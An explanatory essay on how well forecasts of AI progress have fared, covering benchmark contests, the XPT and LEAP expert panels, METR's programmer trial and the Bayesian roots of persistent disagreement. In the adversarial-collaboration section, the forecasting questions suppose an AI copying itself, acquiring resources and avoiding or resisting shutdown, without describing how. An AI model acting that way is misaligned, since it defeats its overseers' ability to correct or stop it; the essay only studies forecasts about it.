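Benchmark forecasts need less judgment to score, because they can usually be checked against a published number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the results.

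| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10: recognising images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

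The MATH result came from Google's language model Minerva, and the company published it on the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Scoring a forecast on a single date can therefore make it look much better or worse than it was.

The forecasters still underestimated the pace. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, so Steinhardt also looked at a forecast without that limit. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

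Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, just after Minerva. By June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, and that he thought the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. That conclusion fits the first year much better than the second, when people who had just seen a large surprise made good forecasts.

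Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament covered more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and Metaculus had settled 69 of them by June 2023. Open Philanthropy checked for bias by finding where each result fell within the crowd's forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, results should fall above and below the median equally often.

The crowd's forecasts on the 69 questions passed this test overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of new research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

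Forecasts that were too high were often much too high. More results fell below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, because those ranges contain 40% and 10% of the probability.

These results don't show that AI systems improved quickly while the resources behind them grew slowly. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, not AI. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

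About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored better than an even spread of probability over the range of possible answers. However, the crowd's average score was well below its average on all of Metaculus's numerical questions, even though this tournament offered prize money. Metaculus had earlier run a tournament with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for that tournament's first resolved questions, but many others were still open.

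### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

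| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The experts were about as far off as Paul Christiano, who had put the probability at 8%. The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and that record was a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

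The experts' lead doesn't prove that they understood AI better. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts good when the field does move fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

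The institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One is to predict that nothing will change, and the other is to extend the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

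This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those. A no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. Extending a trend works better, but it requires enough past results to show one. MATH was only about five months old when Steinhardt's contest opened, and few systems had attempted it.

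One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about the long run. If they did, we could use their short-run scores to decide whose estimates of existential risk to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero.

The mix of topics may have hidden a link between accuracy and concern about AI risk, because someone who expected rapid technical change in general would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on those about hydrogen and carbon capture. All 169 participants were also scored on the same 38 outcomes, so a different few years could have favoured different people. Still, these scores don't currently support either the worried or the unworried participants' views on AI risk. Levermore, writing before these results, had found no evidence either way on whether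 good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Good benchmark forecasts and a bad revenue forecast

The 421 people AI Digest surveyed around the end of 2024 made better benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI, with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, published an analysis of their answers.

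| Measure | Value given at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
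| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Much of the accuracy of the combined median forecast for FrontierMath came from errors cancelling out. The median of the forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

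The results are also less exact than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so earlier and later scores measure slightly different things.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On every benchmark except Cybench, between 76% and 87% of these ranges contained it. For revenue, 58% did. This suggests that participants were too sure about revenue, though it isn't a proper test of calibration because they were all forecasting the same few outcomes.

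Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies combined, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest arose because forecasters underestimated growth, which was a factor of about 4.8.

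Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the *Biological Anchors* report, came third of the 421. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, but too low for revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She points out that this is the opposite of the common belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

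Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high", which forecasters had given a 30% chance. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

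AI Digest found these respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not a typical group. Those who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks about as well as the others. Still, we can infer little from their results about how a broader group would have done.

### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a broader group. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

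In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with what had happened. Most panellists had expected METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. They had also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

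Todd compiled this list before many of the deadlines. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low before then, but nobody can be sure it is too high until the year is over. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. A tally made in October will therefore overstate the share of errors that are underestimates, even if the final results show that most of the panel's errors were underestimates.

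The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, was clearly too low, but reports of the actual score differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, but Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

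The 33% and 53% figures can both be right. The institute treats 33% as a minimum for the final result, and the benchmark's organisers keep adding new problems, so a different model or a different set could have produced the higher score. The sets are also tiny. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so the gap between the two reports could amount to three problems. A model that solves five of 15 problems could plausibly have a true success rate from 12% to 62% on problems of that kind. The experts' 14% for 2026 was too low on either figure, but the move from 33% to 53% is not a precise measure of progress.

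Cotra tried to avoid the narrowness of benchmarks by forecasting whole tasks. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her provisional August scores, which she worked out with help from two AI models.

AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel (a story game with choices), but she wasn't sure it could organise a child's birthday party. It hadn't clearly managed any of the harder tasks. AI systems had found proofs that might belong in a leading mathematics journal, but perhaps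 couldn't write the papers themselves, and nobody had seen one plan a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that tasks that are easy to specify are easier for AI, so the list may favour AI.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasts of the results of METR's 2025 trial were far off in the opposite direction. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time taken by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks actually took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI.

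All three groups got the direction wrong, although many of the forecasters knew the tools well. They were presumably thinking of tasks where AI visibly helps, not of a programmer who already knows the code and has to check and correct what the AI writes. The trial was small, and its 95% range ran from about 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could have been slight, though even that would be far from a predicted time saving of nearly 40%.

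METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some refused to take part. It thought AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026. The experts' forecast was wrong about early 2025, but the first trial's result doesn't show how later tools perform.

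In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than METR's time horizon and forecasts that extend it suggest. He finds that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, someone could forecast a benchmark perfectly and still be wrong about what AI can do for a company.

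Leaders of AI companies have also predicted too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. One of the four was Hinton's about radiologists. The others came from company leaders:

- In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.
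- In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

Musk's forecast was plainly wrong if "smarter" means better at everything. Altman's is harder to grade, because he said only that it might happen and didn't say how large a change would count. Companies started paying for programming agents in 2025. Amodei said in October 2025 that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic and some other companies. But most people had understood him to mean code in general, and by that standard the forecast was wrong.

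The scorecard covers only a few famous statements, so we can't infer from its success rate of one in five how accurate company leaders usually are. Todd, who judges them less harshly, thinks they were a little too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. That rule generously allows up to three times as long, but a forecast that puts an event a year too early may still be more useful than one that puts it decades too late. Company leaders also have a financial reason to make exciting predictions, and they can influence the outcome by deciding what to build.

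### How much evidence the pattern rests on

The errors fall into a rough pattern by type of question.

| Type of question | Usual error | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge and programming | Too low | Steinhardt and Metaculus in 2023 were close; the 2025 survey was too high on SWE-bench Verified |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low in 2025 and 2026 | Todd's forecast for 2026 may be too high |
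| Physical tasks, some games and resistance to altered images | Too high | Pokémon in 2026 |
| Supercomputers and numbers of research papers | Too high | None in these exercises |
| Public concern about AI | Too high | None, but only one question |
| Speed of experienced programmers using AI | Too high in early 2025 | METR's later data point towards a benefit |

The dozens of forecasts behind the first row are not independent, so their number alone doesn't show that people almost always underestimate benchmark scores. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT, and FrontierMath appears in both AI Digest's survey and LEAP. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, so one advance can make the forecasts for several benchmarks too low. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey tend to rise together.

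A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information about the average error as this many independent outcomes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasters' errors on different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (10 / 5.5), and a hundred are equivalent to only about 2. We don't know the true correlation, but adding more benchmarks of the same kind helps much less than it seems to.

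Two advances account for most of the underestimates. In 2022 and 2023, larger and better-trained language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY more than forecasters expected. From late 2024, reasoning models also surprised forecasters, leading to the Olympiad gold and the jumps on FrontierMath. The revenue errors come from two successive years at mostly the same companies. This is real evidence that forecasters expect too little, but it is closer to three or four separate surprises than to dozens.

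A forecaster who responds to an advance by raising every benchmark forecast is betting that another like it is coming soon. People who answered AI Digest's survey just after o3 appeared raised their FrontierMath forecasts a lot, and those forecasts turned out about 10 points too high.

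## Why does the same evidence leave forecasters so far apart?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Enthusiasts and sceptics could agree that the score was genuine and still end up further apart about AGI than before. This can happen even if nobody reasons badly, because Bayes' rule combines new evidence with earlier beliefs but doesn't determine what those earlier beliefs should be.

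### One result, two forecasters

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods suffice for AGI, and Ben thinks there is a 2% chance. A new result comes out that both consider four times as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, because a forecaster only has to multiply them by the likelihood ratio.

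- Ana's odds go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is 80%.
- Ben's odds go from 2 to 98 to 8 to 98, which is about 7.5%.

Both moved in the same direction and by the same factor, but the gap between them grew from 48 percentage points to more than 72. An onlooker might think that Ben had ignored the evidence, when he had nearly quadrupled his estimate. More results of the same kind would eventually bring them together:

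| Results so far | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 94% | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 57% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 84% |

This works only if the results are independent. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so Ana and Ben could wait years for the equivalent of four independent results.

They may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose the result is a record score on a programming test, which the developer achieved by paying experts to write thousands of practice problems. Ana puts the chance of this at 80% if present methods suffice for AGI and 20% if they don't, so her ratio is still four. Ben thinks that methods good enough for AGI wouldn't need so much special practice. He puts the chance at 30% if they suffice and 60% if they don't, so his ratio is one half. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Ana's estimate that present methods suffice rises from 50% to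 80%, while Ben's falls from 2% to about 1%.

Ben's likelihoods could still be an excuse he thought of afterwards. If he really holds them, he should become less sceptical when a developer tries this and no record follows, because growing more sceptical whatever happens would break Bayes' rule.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors must reach identical probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. But even with different priors, Ana should treat Ben's 2% as some evidence if she respects his judgment. When capable people learn each other's forecasts and hardly change their own, they either started from different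 priors or have little respect for each other's judgment.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether forecasters would change their views. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first worked alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth they showed teams the reasoning of other teams. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

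The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, but they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, discussed how to get good forecasts when feedback on accuracy is so slow. One method is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what other skilled forecasters will say and earn rewards for getting that right.

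According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. They did not converge on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

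Karger and colleagues think such disagreement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People can do this more freely when their forecasts won't be checked soon. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

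Only part of this is good evidence of bias. Ana and Ben show that a failure to converge is not enough to establish bias, since people with very different priors can take each other's evidence seriously and remain far apart. The contrast between short and long horizons is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks that only AI far beyond today's will be dangerous should agree with the sceptics about the next few years and disagree about 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain without bias, because they concern what colleagues believe, not what AI will do. They suggest that the worried participants overestimated how widely their views were shared.

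The format may also have limited persuasion. Some participants later said they had lost much of their energy by the time the experts and superforecasters met, months into the tournament. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Other participants thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such complicated subjects.

Very small probabilities are also hard to state. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them would probably be smaller, but the organisers hadn't tested this.

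### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, partly to answer critics who thought the tournament's participants hadn't engaged properly with each other. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds.

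The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

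Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read arguments for taking AI risk seriously and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's position. Afterwards, both groups could state the other's main arguments well. The concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that arguments for AI risk had little real-world evidence to support them.

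Understanding each other changed the two groups' forecasts little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes overstate the discussion's effect, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions would be settled by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent ten minutes on each. They then spent about an hour on each of four questions.

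For each question, a participant estimated the chance of the event (C) and the chance of existential catastrophe (U) if the event happened. The researchers worked out the remaining figure from the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Otherwise, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. This would have been one of the better cruxes for the concerned group.

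The formula also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because that event alone would then contribute more than 0.1% to the total. But a large disagreement can still depend on one near-term question. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, almost entirely because they disagree about whether AI will transform economic growth by 2030, and they would nearly agree once they knew the answer.

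Of the questions the participants identified, the best for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The median answers for five of the questions show why it was so hard to find a shared crux. ("Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

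| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
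| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures don't fit the formula exactly. What mattered to one group was often irrelevant to the other. If alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's estimates would change greatly, but the median sceptic's would not change at all. A finding that AI could evade shutdown would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the sceptics gave it only a 1% chance. Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of transformative AI, would not change the median person's estimate in either group.

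Even when both groups care about an event, they may interpret it differently. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant is likely to imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a minor incident that technically counts. Their conditional forecasts differ partly because they are picturing different events. Similarly, new AI regulation might lower the risk by making companies more careful, but it might also be a sign that AI has become dangerous enough to frighten legislators.

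The concerned group didn't have a settled view of such signals either. In the ten-minute version of one question, AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The group's median estimate of existential risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the hour-long version, it was 17% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. The comparison isn't exact because the organisers had tightened the question in between. But a deadly accident would plausibly be both evidence of danger and a reason for governments to act, and even people who share a worldview can weigh those differently.

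### What they still disagreed about

The two groups largely agreed about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

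The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. The forecasts were close partly because the question was broader, with severe outcomes including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The longer period must also account for much of the agreement, because the medians were 32% and 1% for the narrower event of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Many of the sceptics expected AI to go badly wrong, but only after this century.

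These dates reflected beliefs that have little to do with AI in particular. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and were more willing to follow a long argument to its conclusion. The groups differed in outside view as well as in theory, since each compared AI with a different set of past cases. Forecasting questions that resolve by 2030 are unlikely to settle which set is better.

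Debate about AI may still change minds. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and people with moderate views might have moved more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a later survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly on other subjects, and found that such mixed results are common. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could run experiments together, while the AI groups could only argue about events that hadn't happened.

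### What a benchmark score is evidence of

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, gives a better idea of ordinary disagreement because it didn't recruit people for their opposing views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

Suppose one expert predicts that AI will assist with 20% of working hours, another predicts 40%, and each thinks they could easily be off by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two predictions are each 10 points from their average of 30%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

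In LEAP, 49% of the variation in forecasts was within experts and 51% was between them. Anyone who relied on a single expert would see only about half the variation, even if that expert gave an honest range. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. If any of the 2026 claims to have solved such a problem holds up, the experts below 30% will have Brier scores of at least 0.49 on this question, and those above 81% will have scores of less than 0.04.

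People may disagree about the distant future because they expect different things in the near future, or because they draw different conclusions from the same expectations. We can compare these explanations using AI Digest's survey. Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared how accurately the two groups had forecast 2025 results on five benchmarks. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time, so neither group was clearly better.

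Forecasters with short timelines tended to predict higher scores, for instance on FrontierMath, but their predictions were about as far from the results as everyone else's. So the disagreement about when AGI will arrive may come partly from different expectations about benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks different interpretations of benchmarks also matter. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who then had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress towards AGI.

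Suppose Ana and Ben agree that if a benchmark tracks general ability, a record score has an 80% chance of occurring when present methods suffice for AGI and a 10% chance when they don't. They also agree that if the benchmark only reflects practice on similar problems, the chance is 50% either way. But Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that the benchmark tracks general ability, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance.

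- For Ana, the chance of a record is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% if present methods suffice, and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% if they don't. Her likelihood ratio is 5.5.
- For Ben, the same sums give 53% and 46%. His likelihood ratio is about 1.15.

The record raises Ana's estimate from 50% to about 85%, and Ben's from 2% to 2.3%. They could predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about AGI indefinitely, because the scores wouldn't test the belief they disagree about. A test of whether high-scoring systems can do unfamiliar work would be more useful.

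The survey is limited evidence for this account. About 90% of its respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the "long timeline" group contained few real sceptics. One year of results may also happen to fit what both groups expected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with AI companies' revenue as a possible exception.

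### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped run both of the persuasion studies, found that disagreements like these often persist after forecasts come true or fail, when they should shrink. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported on 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over nearly two decades they gave him more than 82,000 probabilities. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

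As a group, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each of the three possible answers an equal chance, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

Tetlock then looked for what distinguished the better forecasters. Style of thinking mattered, while political leaning and professional status made little difference. He used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between two types taken from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where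 they knew the most facts they could fit to their idea.

Hedgehogs also changed their minds less when they were wrong. For some questions, Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He used the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to calculate how much each expert should revise their beliefs under Bayes' rule once the outcome was known. When their forecasts failed, foxes made more than half the required revision and hedgehogs about a fifth. Different likelihood ratios can't explain this gap, because the calculation already used each expert's own ratios.

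Some experts whose forecasts failed said that they had been almost right. Those who expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which independence lost by about one percentage point. Others said that they were wrong only on timing, or that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast. Some argued that they had made the right mistake, since it was better to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Each defence is sometimes true, but the experts used them unevenly, since those whose forecasts had come true seldom added that they had almost been wrong.

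"Wrong only on timing" is an especially tempting defence in AI, and sometimes a good one. Driverless taxis did arrive, but after the deadlines Google and Ford had set, and a computer became the world's best chess player 30 years after Simon's deadline. Even so, a missed date should make forecasters less confident in the view behind the forecast. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a method will lead to AGI. They think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date if they are right about the method and a 10% chance if they are wrong. If the date passes without AGI, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22, so their odds on the method fall from 9:1 to 2:1, or from 90% to 67%. The same arithmetic applies to sceptics when a system passes a test they expected it to fail.

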